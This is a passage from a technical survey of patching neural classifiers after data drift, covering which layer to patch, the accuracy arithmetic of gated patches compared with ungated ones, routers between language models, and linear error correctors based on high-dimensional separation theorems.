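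### Correcting a layer instead of reading it

A patch that reads a late layer has to learn the final classification from scratch. A patch can instead correct the features inside the network and let the remaining frozen layers classify them. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for convolutional networks that fail on noisy images.

They divide the network into stages, which are groups of layers with outputs of the same size, and look for the stage most responsible for each error. They attach a small classifier, called a probe, to the output of each stage. For a misclassified image, they compute how strongly each weight in the stage affects the log-probability that the probe assigns to the label. They square these gradients and average them over the stage, which estimates the Fisher information. They treat the stage with the highest average as the faulty one.

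A gate learns to predict these values for new images. If the predictions for all the stages add up to more than a threshold, the patch corrects the stage with the highest value. The patch K takes that stage's input, Mᵢ, and the system adds the result to the stage's normal output:

corrected output = Mᵢ₊₁ + K(Mᵢ)

Fang and colleagues search for a patch design automatically. They sample 200 candidates built from standard operations, such as convolution and pooling, and score them on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The resulting patches have 70,000 to 110,000 weights, in networks of 0.8 to 2.5 million.

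In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the patches trained on 100 labelled failures and a few thousand of the original images. Averaged over 15 kinds of noise, the three repaired networks got 34% to 37% of the remaining failures right. The best competing method, which retrains the whole network on altered versions of the original images, got 31% to 32% right. The unrepaired networks had got all of these cases wrong, so this is real progress, but the repaired networks still got nearly two thirds wrong. Fang and colleagues report no test in which the patch always corrects the same stage or has a fixed design, so it is hard to say how much the search for the faulty stage and the search for a patch contributed. The method also couldn't add new classes, which the transfer streams require, because the output layer is frozen.

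Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied more directly which layer needs correcting. They trained one block of an existing network on the new data and froze the rest. Unlike patching, this changes the base classifier, but it shows which part of the network each kind of drift affects. Training the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes, such as different vegetables within the class "vegetables", and the last layer when the relation between features and labels changed. In one test, they reversed the ten labels of CIFAR-10, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Training the best single block gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for training all of them.

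A two-layer network shows why this happens. Write its output as v·φ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the second layer's, and φ is ReLU. Suppose the drift turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the correct outputs stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not be enough. If B uses only the left one of two pixels and the drift swaps them, the value B used is now in the right pixel, and no choice of v can recover it. Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv repairs the network, but changing B may not. If v contains only positive numbers and t is negative, the correct outputs can be negative, but no choice of B can make the network's output negative.

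The best layer to correct and the best layer for a patch to read can be at opposite ends of the network. Kauschke and Lehmann's patches worked best on the last convolutional layer, even when the images themselves had been flipped. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results, because they keep all the later layers, which can still use the corrected first block's output. A patch that reads the first block has to replace all those layers with a single hidden one.

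An owner often won't know what kind of drift has occurred. Lee and colleagues tried an automatic method that trains each layer faster the larger its gradients are relative to its weights. It matched or beat training the whole network on all seven tasks, but did worse than training each block separately and picking the best on held-out data. Its accuracy was 81.4% compared with 82.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and 87.7% compared with 93.8% on the reversed labels. PatchNAS also uses gradients to choose a stage, so it may sometimes choose badly too.

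### Vision transformers

Kauschke and Lehmann didn't test transformers, which are now the usual design for large image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a feedforward network, which processes each square separately. Each block adds its results to its input, as in residual networks.

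Most of the relevant research trains probes on different layers of a frozen transformer. A probe is in effect a patch without a gate, and usually without a hidden layer, so the results are fairly direct evidence about which engagement layer to choose.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, compared the last layer with the best earlier one on several kinds of shifted data. With plenty of labels from the shifted data, the earlier layer did 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points better in residual networks. In transformers, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points, so the choice of layer seems to matter less there. The best layer also varied with the dataset, and in residual networks it was sometimes well before the last block. The earlier layer's advantage tended to grow when labels were scarce, reaching 27 points on one dataset. Labels are also scarce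 just after a drift, when the owner most needs the rule for residual networks, so the rule may be least reliable then.

Stronger shifts favour earlier layers in transformers too. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a transformer with 86 million weights. The more the new images differed from its training data, the worse the last blocks did, while the middle blocks held up better. After they fine-tuned it on the new images, the end of the network was best again.

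A much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), found that the position within a block can matter more than the choice of block. It used nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. In 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, the best place to read was inside a feedforward network, just after its activation function (the counterpart of ReLU). The output of a block, where most people attach their probes, was best in only 5.9%. The best block was most often the final one, but it moved earlier as image corruption became more severe.

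This partly agrees with the rules for older networks, where the best layers were also late (except in fully connected networks) and always came after ReLU. But some of the advantage of a probe inside the feedforward network may come from its having more weights, since the activations there are typically about four times as numerous as the block's outputs. The probes in the corruption test had also trained only on clean images, whereas a patch trains on labelled cases from after the drift, so it might not need to read from a layer as far from the end of the network.

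Reading several layers at once may be better than choosing one. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, trained a small probe on each of the 12 layers of a frozen transformer. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier probe was right on 18% to 76% of the cases that the last probe got wrong. These figures overstate the value of the earlier layers, because nobody knows in advance which probe will be right, and with only two classes any probe that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Still, a small network that combined the layers achieved 45% of the possible improvement over the best single layer, and combining only the deeper layers kept most of the benefit.

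Small corrections inside a transformer can achieve much more than a simple classifier at the end. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) adds an adapter to each frozen block. The adapter reduces the block's output to r numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original output. On photographs of house numbers, a linear classifier on the last layer of a small transformer scored 44.5%, while adapters with about 1% as many trainable weights as the full network scored 95.3%. A patch with a hidden layer, or one that read a different layer, might have closed some of the gap. As with the width of a patch, further increases in adapter size helped less and less. On CIFAR-10, increasing r from 8 to 32 added 0.27 percentage points, and going from 32 to 64 added another 0.10.

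No single depth is best for these corrections either. *BLEND* (2026), a paper on adapting models that combine images and text, found early blocks best for some datasets and late blocks best for others. Lee and colleagues saw the same in a transformer fine-tuned in parts. For medical images from a new hospital, where the lighting differed, training the first layer gave 95.6% and training the last three gave 87.5%. For satellite images from other places and years, training the last three layers gave 44.9% and training the first gave 36.0%.

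The final block is therefore a reasonable first choice for a patch on a transformer, but this rule is weaker than the ones for convolutional and residual networks, especially after a severe drift. None of these transformer studies tested a gated patch on a stream with delayed labels, and the advice to use 512 to 2,048 units remains untested on transformers. Because the base classifier already computes all its layers for every input, an owner could train patches on several layers side by side, score each patch by test-then-train, and use whichever has been doing best.

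## The gate: when choosing between two models helps

An ungated patch, like those in the experiments on layers and sizes, is simpler than the full system. On many streams it ends up with more than 90% accuracy, so a gate is worth adding only if it raises accuracy further.

The argument for a gate has three premises:

- The base classifier is still right on much of the new data.
- A gate can recognise the inputs that the base classifier gets wrong.
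- A patch does better if it only has to handle those inputs, because the problem is smaller.

Kauschke, Lehmann and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Patching Deep Neural Networks for Nonstationary Environments*, assume that the original network still classifies most cases well. But in Kauschke and Lehmann's ten streams, the original network correctly classified more than half of the images after the drift in only 8 of the 30 combinations of stream and network design. It did best on NIST-appear, at 65% to 70%, and scored around 50% on MNIST-appear and MNIST-rotate. It scored 13% to 17% on NIST-flip and NIST-remap, and zero on the two transfer streams, where every class is new.

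The appear streams come closest to the situation patching is meant for. Five of the ten classes in MNIST-appear are old, as are 26 of the 36 in NIST-appear. The base classifier's accuracy nearly matches those shares, so it apparently still classified the old characters correctly and failed only on the new ones.

### The accuracy of a gated classifier

How much the other two premises matter depends on how the patch was trained. An inclusive patch trains on all the cases labelled since the drift. An exclusive patch trains only on those the base classifier got wrong, so it specializes in the error region and may do badly elsewhere.

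Five numbers determine the accuracy of the whole system:

- a is the accuracy of the base classifier after the drift.
- s is the share of the base classifier's errors that the gate sends to the patch.
- f is the share of its correct answers that the gate sends to the patch by mistake (false alarms).
- w is the patch's accuracy on the cases the base classifier gets wrong.
- r is the patch's accuracy on the cases the base classifier gets right.

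If the gate's mistakes are unrelated to the patch's mistakes within each of these two groups, then

accuracy = a[(1 − f) + f·r] + (1 − a)·s·w

The first term covers the cases the base classifier gets right. The gate keeps the base classifier's answer for a share 1 − f of them, and the patch gets a share r of the rest right. The second term covers the base classifier's errors, which are corrected only if the gate sends them to the patch and the patch gets them right.

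Without a gate, the accuracy is a·r + (1 − a)·w. Subtracting this from the formula above shows that the gate helps when

a(1 − f)(1 − r) > (1 − a)(1 − s)w

The left side is the share of cases the gate saves by keeping the base classifier's correct prediction when the patch would have been wrong. The right side is the share it loses by keeping the base classifier's wrong prediction when the patch would have been right.

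The table applies the formula to assumed numbers. The inclusive patch is right on 92% of inputs, whether or not the base classifier gets them right (r = w = 0.92). The exclusive patch is right on 97% of the base classifier's errors (w = 0.97) but only 30% of other inputs (r = 0.30).

| Base accuracy | Gate | Inclusive patch | Exclusive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.920 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | s = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
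| 0.5 | Perfect | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.920 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | s = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| 0.9 | Perfect | 0.992 | 0.997 |

When the base classifier is right half the time, adding a gate that is 90% accurate makes the inclusive patch slightly less accurate. Out of 1,000 cases, the gate correctly leaves 450 with the base classifier, and the patch would have got 36 of those wrong. But the gate also leaves 50 cases that the base classifier gets wrong, and the patch would have got 46 of those right, so the gate adds ten mistakes overall. When the base classifier is right 90% of the time, the same gate raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

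When a = 0.5, and the gate and the inclusive patch are each as accurate on one group as on the other, the condition reduces to the gate being more accurate than the patch. This is hard to achieve once the patch has had time to learn.

As the patch improves, the base classifier must therefore be more accurate for a gate to help. The same 90% gate helps an inclusive patch that is right on 60% of cases whenever the base classifier is right on more than 14% of them. The base classifier must be right on more than 56% of cases if the patch is right on 92%, and on more than 84% if the patch is right on 98%. A gate should help most just after a drift and may lower accuracy later as the patch improves, even if neither the gate nor the base classifier has got worse.

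The assumptions behind these figures probably overstate the gated accuracy slightly. Cases that the base classifier gets right tend to be easy, so an inclusive patch is likely to do better on them than on the others. If the patch still scores 92% overall but r is 0.95 and w is 0.89, the gated accuracy at a = 0.5 falls from 0.910 to 0.898. The gate and the patch may also fail on the same images, since they use the same activations, and this could raise or lower the gated accuracy. If the gate misses an error on a badly written digit that the patch would also have got wrong, the miss doesn't lower accuracy. But a false alarm on an equally bad digit is more likely than usual to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

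### The oracle gate

An oracle gate is a hypothetical gate that always makes the best choice, so a case counts as right if either model is right. Kauschke and Lehmann used it to test whether an exclusive patch benefits from having a smaller problem to learn. They left out the transfer streams, where the base classifier is always wrong and the two kinds of training are therefore identical.

On each of the other eight streams, the exclusive patch gave the higher average accuracy, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest difference was on NIST-appear, where the pair scored 95.68% with an exclusive patch and 92.42% with an inclusive one. The exclusive patch also gave the higher final accuracy on seven of the eight.

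The exclusive and inclusive patches differed most on the two appear streams, where the base classifier did relatively well and left little to correct. The figures appear to be averages over the three network designs. If so, the exclusive patch correctly classified about 87% of the examples the base classifier got wrong on NIST-appear, compared with 77% for the inclusive patch. On NIST-flip, where the base classifier was wrong about 84% of the time, the two patches were less than one percentage point apart.

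This supports the premise about smaller problems, but the oracle comparison doesn't count the difficulty that moves from the patch to the gate, which is at least part of the total. In NIST-appear, the base classifier was trained only on letters and the new classes are all digits. An exclusive patch therefore trains almost entirely on digits and never has to distinguish a 0 from an O or a 1 from an I. An oracle gate sends the 0s to the patch and the Os to the base classifier, but a real gate has to learn to distinguish them.

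Oracle accuracy also counts lucky guesses. A patch that guessed at random among ten classes would correct about a tenth of the base classifier's errors, and the oracle would select exactly those guesses. At a = 0.5 this would raise the score from 50% to 55%, although no real gate could benefit from such a patch. Oracle accuracy is an upper limit, and there is no reason to expect a real gate to come close to it.

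### Real gates compared with the ungated patch

Kauschke and Lehmann built the gate as a neural network with the same input as the patch and the same design, a single hidden layer of 512 units. It has two outputs, "error" and "no error". Like the patch, it trains further on each new batch.

To see how the benefit depends on the base classifier, they varied how many classes it knew before the drift. A convolutional network first learned between two digits (0 and 1) and nine (all except 9), and the remaining digits appeared with the drift. They did the same with NIST, in 14 steps. The table gives selected results as average accuracy in per cent.

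| Stream | Base alone | Inclusive, no gate | Inclusive, gated | Semi-exclusive, gated | Exclusive, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 21.64 | 85.36 | 84.56 | 84.57 | 82.41 |
| NIST | 43.57 | 88.51 | 87.24 | 87.27 | 84.17 |
| NIST | 64.50 | 91.07 | 90.30 | 90.26 | 88.46 |
| NIST | 69.86 | 91.44 | 91.55 | 91.59 | 90.35 |
| NIST | 85.43 | 91.72 | 93.02 | 93.04 | 92.73 |
| MNIST | 50.76 | 92.90 | 92.07 | 91.91 | 90.10 |
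| MNIST | 70.15 | 94.08 | 94.28 | 94.07 | 93.05 |
| MNIST | 88.77 | 94.56 | 96.71 | 96.79 | 96.59 |

When the base classifier's accuracy was about 65% or lower, the ungated patch always had the highest average accuracy. Above that, gated systems began to do better, and at 88.77% the best of them was ahead by more than two points. As in the worked example, the exclusive patch was better than the inclusive patch with an oracle, but with a real gate it was worse in every test.

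The gated system at 88.77% also recovered in 1.0 batches, compared with 6.1 for the ungated patch. Recovery meant reaching an accuracy of about 89%, and the base classifier was almost there by itself. The ungated patch started from random weights and had to relearn the nine digits that the base classifier already knew. The faster recovery therefore mainly shows the benefit of continuing to use a base classifier that is still right nine times out of ten.

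The NIST results also fit the prediction that a gate helps more early than later. Gated patches recovered sooner than the ungated one when the base classifier's accuracy was at least about 54%. Their average accuracy was higher when the base classifier reached about 70%, but their final accuracy was higher only when it reached about 85%. With a base classifier at 70%, the best gated patch recovered in 3.9 batches instead of 6.7, but finished at 93.96% accuracy, compared with 94.51% for the ungated patch.

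The 65% threshold shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because it comes from drifts in which new classes appear and the old ones stay the same. The base classifiers in these tests also differed in more than accuracy. Those that had learned more classes had more useful features, which helped every patch that used them.

On the original ten streams, adding the gate to an inclusive patch usually lowered average accuracy. With fully connected and convolutional base classifiers, it lowered accuracy in 16 of the 20 combinations and raised it in 4. One of the four gains was on NIST-appear, and the other three were on streams of rotating characters, with base classifiers that were right in only about a third to a half of cases. Because the characters kept rotating, the patch was always a little out of date and never became very accurate, which made it easier for the gate to improve on the patch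 alone.

The gate's worst result with a convolutional network was on MNIST-remap, where images of the digits 5 to 9 take over the labels 0 to 4. Final accuracy was 98.74% with the ungated patch and 91.77% with the gate. By the formula, the gate must have left about 11% of the base classifier's errors uncorrected. The base classifier was right on about a third of the new images, presumably by accident, for example because an 8 resembles a 3 and had taken over its label. There may have been no clear pattern in these accidents for the gate to learn, whereas the patch only had to learn five new shapes.

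### Is the gate's task easier than the patch's?

A gate chooses between two answers and a NIST patch between 36, so the gate's task is much easier at first. In one example, the patch was right on 61.5% of the first batch after training, while the gate was right on more than 85%. Part of this difference came from imbalance in the data. If the base classifier is right 80% of the time, a gate that always predicts "no error" is 80% accurate, even though it never sends anything to the patch.

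The patch's accuracy later caught up with the gate's. By the end of the stream, the two were about equal in one example, and the gate's was slightly lower in another. Kauschke and Lehmann conclude that predicting the base classifier's errors must be much harder than telling two characters apart, and they name the gate's accuracy as the main weakness of the whole method. When the patch alone is right 95% of the time, even a gate that is wrong only a few per cent of the time can easily lose more correct predictions than it gains.

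Some of the gate's mistakes come from overfitting (learning accidental details of the training cases). In the final experiments, Kauschke and Lehmann used dropout, which switches off random units during training so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Using dropout in both the patch and the gate gave better results than using it only in the patch. With convolutional base classifiers, switching off a quarter of the inputs and half of the hidden units raised the average accuracy of a gated inclusive patch from 85.85% to 86.14%. The ungated patch gained about as much, from 87.01% to 87.42%, so it remained more accurate than the gated one.

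### Semi-exclusive training

An exclusive patch performs badly on false alarms because it has never trained on anything like them. Semi-exclusive training fixes this by adding those cases to the patch's training data. Once the labels for a batch arrive, the patch trains on every case that the base classifier got wrong, the gate flagged as an error, or both.

In the worked example, the base classifier gets 500 of 1,000 cases wrong and the gate raises 50 false alarms. An exclusive patch trains on 500 cases, a semi-exclusive patch on 550 and an inclusive patch on all 1,000. The semi-exclusive patch's extra 50 cases are the kind that the gate will keep sending to it by mistake. If training on them raised r for such cases from 0.30 to 0.88 and lowered w only from 0.97 to 0.96, the gated accuracy would rise from 0.902 to 0.926, above the ungated inclusive patch's 0.920.

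The patch's training data also change with the quality of the gate. A poor gate just after the drift wrongly flags many cases, so the patch learns to handle a wide range of inputs. As the gate improves, it raises fewer false alarms and the patch can specialise more.

In the tests that varied the number of known classes, semi-exclusive training had higher average accuracy than exclusive training all 22 times, but it was always within 0.4 points of gated inclusive training. The patch seems to have become robust to false alarms without gaining much from having a smaller problem to solve. No method of training the patch can fix errors that the gate fails to send to it.

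The results on the ten streams are similar. Kauschke and Lehmann count how often each method came first among ten competitors. Among the gated methods, inclusive training had the best average accuracy eight times, semi-exclusive three times and exclusive never. On final accuracy, semi-exclusive training came first six times and inclusive four. These counts ignore how close the results were, and the differences between inclusive and semi-exclusive training were often very small. Inclusive training is the safer choice, and also simpler because the patch's training data don't depend on the gate.

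### What the gate should predict

The gates so far predict only whether the base classifier will be wrong. In the thesis, Kauschke describes the gate as determining which of the two networks is better suited to a case, which is a different task. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for choosing between two fixed classifiers. It uses the second one when

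P(second is right | x) − P(first is right | x) > c

Here c expresses the resources needed to run the second classifier as an equally bad loss of accuracy. A patch usually needs few resources, so c can be close to zero. The gate should then pick the model that is more likely to be right, and a wrong choice lowers the chance of a correct prediction by the difference between the two models' probabilities of being right.

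Suppose an inclusive patch is right 92% of the time on every kind of input. The gate should then send it any case where the base classifier has more than an 8% chance of being wrong. But a gate with the outputs "error" and "no error" normally picks the more probable one, so it uses the patch only when the chance of an error is above 50%.

Here, failing to send an error loses a correct answer 92% of the time, while a false alarm does so only 8% of the time, so it would make sense to accept many more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. If a lower threshold raised s from 0.90 to 0.98 and f from 0.1 to 0.3, then at a = 0.5 the gated inclusive patch would go from 0.910 to 0.939, and the gate would now help. The exclusive patch would drop from 0.902 to 0.870, because false alarms often make it lose correct answers.

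A threshold that is too high may explain a good part of the disappointing results. It would make the gate send too few cases to the patch, and Kauschke and Lehmann observe this late in a stream. They don't report testing a lower threshold. The test would be easy to run, because the gate and the patch could stay as they are.

A lower threshold isn't enough if the patch is much better on some inputs than on others, as an exclusive patch is. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small network trained on all the ImageNet classes with a larger one trained on every dog picture and a varying share of the rest. When the larger network was trained on all the pictures, a rule that used only the small network's confidence did about as well as one that used both networks' confidence. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures, the first rule sent it many kinds of pictures it couldn't classify,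 and the rule that used both networks' confidence did much better.

They also trained gates to predict the difference directly. Each training case is labeled 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. These gates did better than simple confidence with the dog specialist and in a test resembling label shift, where both models had been trained on data with many rare classes and were then tested on all the classes in equal numbers. In that test, the gate learned to send the rare classes to the larger network, which was better at them.

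Such a gate can overfit too. One gate, paired with a specialist whose training data included 8% of the other pictures, did well on its own training data but poorly on new pictures, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. Kauschke and Lehmann's gates have 512 units, and just after a drift they have only a single batch of roughly 500 to 1,400 images to train on.

In patching, the labels for such a gate could come from the patch's test-then-train results. They would be slightly out of date, because the patch changes with each batch, and very unbalanced. With a = 0.5 and an inclusive patch that is 92% accurate, only 4% of cases would have the label −1, meaning that the base classifier is right and the patch is wrong, if the two models' errors are unrelated. A gate could therefore improve on the patch by at most four percentage points, and it would have few of these cases to learn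 from.

### A gate that predicts the patch's errors

Kauschke and Lehmann instead trained the gate to predict whether the patch will classify an input correctly. If the gate predicts that it will, the patch classifies the input. Otherwise, the base classifier does.

They give two arguments for training the gate to predict the patch's errors rather than the base classifier's. First, the base classifier is a large network, so its errors may be too complicated for a gate with one hidden layer to predict, while the patch is about as simple as the gate. Second, the gate sends most cases to the base classifier just after a drift, when the patch makes many mistakes, and sends more to the patch as it learns. The argument against is that the patch changes with every batch, so the gate has to keep relearning which errors to predict, whereas the base classifier never changes.

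Gates on patch errors took first place more often than gates on base errors on every measure. The counts were seven to four for average accuracy, seven to three for final accuracy, and eleven to six for recovery speed.

The accuracies suggest that the gate helped mainly by avoiding harm. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for inclusive patches on convolutional base classifiers.

| Stream | No gate | Gate on base errors | Gate on patch errors |
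|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-appear | 92.90 | 92.07 | 93.01 |
| MNIST-flip | 94.46 | 90.34 | 94.56 |
| MNIST-remap | 94.86 | 88.42 | 94.89 |
| NIST-appear | 91.44 | 91.55 | 91.38 |
| NIST-flip | 90.48 | 89.18 | 90.52 |
| NIST-remap | 93.67 | 92.63 | 93.46 |

On these streams, the gate on patch errors always scored within about 0.2 points of using no gate. Once the patch is right 95% of the time, a gate that predicts its errors will mostly predict success, so the system behaves almost like an ungated patch. This is much better than losing six points on MNIST-remap, but it gives little reason to use a gate.

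Another formula shows when this kind of gate fails. Let q be the accuracy of the patch, u the share of its errors that the gate sends to the base classifier, and v the share of its correct answers that the gate sends there by mistake. Suppose the base classifier gets a share b of both right. Compared with the ungated patch, accuracy changes by

(1 − q)·u·b − q·v·(1 − b)

If the base classifier is always wrong, as in the transfer streams, b is zero and the change is −q·v. The gate can then only lower accuracy, however well it recognises the patch's errors, because every case it sends to the base classifier gets a wrong answer. A gate trained on base errors soon learns to send everything to the patch, since all its training cases in these streams have the label "error". On NIST-transfer with a residual network, average accuracy was 77.83% for the ungated patch, 77.65% with the gate on base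 errors and 75.88% with the gate on patch errors.

The gate reduced accuracy only slightly where the patch learned quickly, as on MNIST-transfer with a convolutional network, because a good patch has few predicted errors. The loss lasted until the end of the stream on NIST-transfer with a fully connected network, where the patch learned slowly. There, the ungated patch finished at 73.35% accuracy and the one with a gate on patch errors at 71.8%.

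In the rotate streams, drift is continuous. Each batch is turned further than the last, so the patch's errors on one batch are a poor guide to its errors on the next, while the base classifier's errors at any given angle stay the same. The gate on base errors had the higher average accuracy in five of the six combinations of rotate stream and network design. On NIST-rotate with a fully connected network, it averaged 38.49%, while the gate on patch errors averaged 33.54%, below the ungated patch's 37.73%. The exception was a residual network on MNIST-rotate, where the gate on patch errors was about two points more accurate.

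Both failures occur because each gate predicts the errors of only one model. The gate on patch errors doesn't account for the possibility that the base classifier may be useless, and the gate on base errors doesn't account for how good the patch has become. A single labelled batch is enough to measure the base classifier's accuracy, so an owner who finds that it now fails on everything can avoid the first failure by switching the gate off.

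### Gates between language models

A gate that compares both models seems like the obvious remedy. There is now a lot of experience with similar gates called routers, which choose which of several language models should answer a user's query. Most routers estimate each model's chance of answering correctly and pick the model with the highest. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks.

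Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The five leading methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and a simple method that relies on the most similar known queries was within 0.4 points of the best on every benchmark. Part of an oracle's lead could be luck, as with the patch that guesses at random. To check this, Lu and colleagues had each model answer every query in one benchmark ten times, and counted the model as right on a query only if most of its answers were correct. Oracle accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gap was not due to luck.

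The routers had mainly learned which models are good in general. This works for queries that most models can answer, but not for queries that only a few can answer, because the best model overall often gets those wrong. Such queries made up 14% of the same benchmark but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. More than ten times as much training data, together with larger networks and further training, added only 1.24 points on average.

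*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 language models and 21 datasets, found much the same: several recent and commercial routers failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores. The best single model scored 68.01, the best router 71.94 and the oracle 91.64, so the router achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement. Even choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight gave only 73.10. Most of the oracle's lead therefore depends on distinguishing between queries within a dataset, much as a gate has to distinguish between images within a class.

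These results make it unlikely that a better training target alone would bring a gate close to the oracle. But routers usually have to choose before any model has begun to answer, because running every model would defeat the purpose. Lu and colleagues suggest giving them part of each model's answer as an extra input. Patching doesn't have this limitation, because the base classifier has to run at least as far as the engagement layer and the patch adds little computation. An owner could run both models on every input and give the gate both sets of class scores. Kauschke and Lehmann's gates had only the activations of the engagement layer, so they had to predict whether an answer would be right without using the answer.

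## When a classifier's errors can be recognised

The gates were the weak point of Kauschke and Lehmann's method, but mathematicians working with Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin are more optimistic about recognising errors. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) prove in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* that a single linear rule can usually separate one error from a very large number of correct answers in a space with many dimensions. A formula gives the rule directly, without repeated rounds of training.

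They call their device a corrector. Like a gated patch, it leaves the original system unchanged and adds two parts: a classifier that recognises situations where the risk of error is high, and a new rule for answering in those situations. The corrector can use the original system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. The theory is about the added classifier, which acts as the gate.

### Building a linear corrector

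Suppose an engineer has found one error and has recorded the network's activations for it and for many other cases. The corrector takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all the recorded activations, so that the centre of the data is at zero.
2. Find the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), drop those with hardly any variation, and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and it stops one large activation from dominating the rest.
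3. Project each new case z onto the direction of the known error x, by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is the inner product (x, z).
4. Flag the case if (x, z) is greater than α(x, x), where α is a threshold of at most 1.

For example, two uncorrelated activations might have averages of 50 and 10 and standard deviations of 10 and 2. An error with activations of 70 and 12 is then standardised to x = (2, 1), so (x, x) = 5. With α = 0.8, the corrector flags any case whose score, its inner product with x, is above 0.8 × 5 = 4. A new case with activations of 68 and 11.8 becomes (1.8, 0.9) and scores 4.5, so its answer comes from the new rule. A case with activations of 55 and 14 becomes (0.5, 2) and scores 3, so it keeps its original answer.

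The engineer can use Fisher's linear discriminant to recognise several errors at once. This classical method separates two groups along the line between their averages, adjusted for the spread within each group.

### The separation theorem

A point x is separable from a set of points Y if (x, y) ≤ α(x, x) for every y in Y. A corrector built on x would then flag none of them. The simplest theorem in the 2018 paper has three conditions for data with n dimensions:

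- All the points lie in a ball of radius 1, so there are no extreme outliers.
- The point x comes from a distribution whose density is nowhere more than C/rⁿ times that of an even spread over the ball. C is a constant and r is between 1/(2α) and 1. This prevents a tiny region from holding a large share of the probability.
- The threshold α is greater than 1/2, and Y has fewer than θ(2rα)ⁿ/C points.

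Then x is separable from all of Y with probability greater than 1 − θ.

In a corrector, x is the error and Y is the set of correct answers. The theorem assumes nothing about where the points in Y came from, which is useful after a drift, when old and new cases follow different distributions.

In the proof, the positions of x that would prevent separation for any one y form a ball of radius at most 1/(2α). A ball's volume in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so with α = 0.8 this ball fills at most 0.9% of the unit ball in ten dimensions and less than a ten-billionth of it in fifty. The density condition limits the probability that x lies in such a small ball, and multiplying that limit by the number of points in Y bounds the probability that x lies in any of the balls.

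Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, give an example with α = 0.8, r = 0.9, C = 1 and θ = 0.01. In n dimensions, the limit on the size of Y is then 0.01 × 1.44ⁿ. This is less than one point in ten dimensions, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The limit rises to 91 points in 25 dimensions, about 828,000 in 50, and 68 trillion in 100.

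Separation often works in fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how many were separable from all the others with α = 1. The table shows the median percentage of separable points over 50 runs.

| Dimensions | Points spread evenly in a cube | Points from a normal distribution |
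|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 27.4 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| 30 | 99.9 | 98.2 |

### Known errors and future errors

The theorem applies to an error the engineer has already found, but a gate has to catch future errors. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, describe a test in which a single linear rule removed several false alarms without harming the rest of the system's performance. Those false alarms were already labelled, so the test shows that known errors are separable but provides little evidence about new ones.

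*Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the difference with a result about learning any class from a few examples, which can be applied to a class of errors. Suppose the errors are spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball, and the engineer builds a corrector from one of them with α = 1. The chance that it flags another error is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is one in 8 in two dimensions, one in 2,048 in ten and about one in two billion in thirty. Averaging the rule over 100 known errors could raise the chance in ten dimensions to at most 4.8%.

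Lowering the corrector's threshold doesn't help much. In high dimensions, the corrector flags almost no points until the boundary passes through the centre of the ball, and then it flags about half of all points.

The property that makes a known error easy to separate from correct answers also makes it easy to separate from the next error. A useful gate needs errors that resemble each other more than they resemble correct answers. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points, each spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. If the centres are at least 2 apart, the balls don't overlap and a linear rule separates the groups perfectly, even in one dimension. If the centres are too close, the best linear rule is little better than chance, even in high dimensions. Between these extremes, more dimensions help because they reduce the distance needed for near-perfect separation.

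Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, notes that the earlier theorems separate points within one dataset and don't apply directly to two different real datasets. Zhang proves a theorem for two classes. It requires that the classes have different averages, that the total variance of each stay bounded as the number of dimensions grows, and that the direction of projection meet a further condition. Errors on one side of the correct answers could meet the first requirement, but errors scattered at random among the correct answers would not, because both groups would have the same average.

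### Low dimensions and clusters

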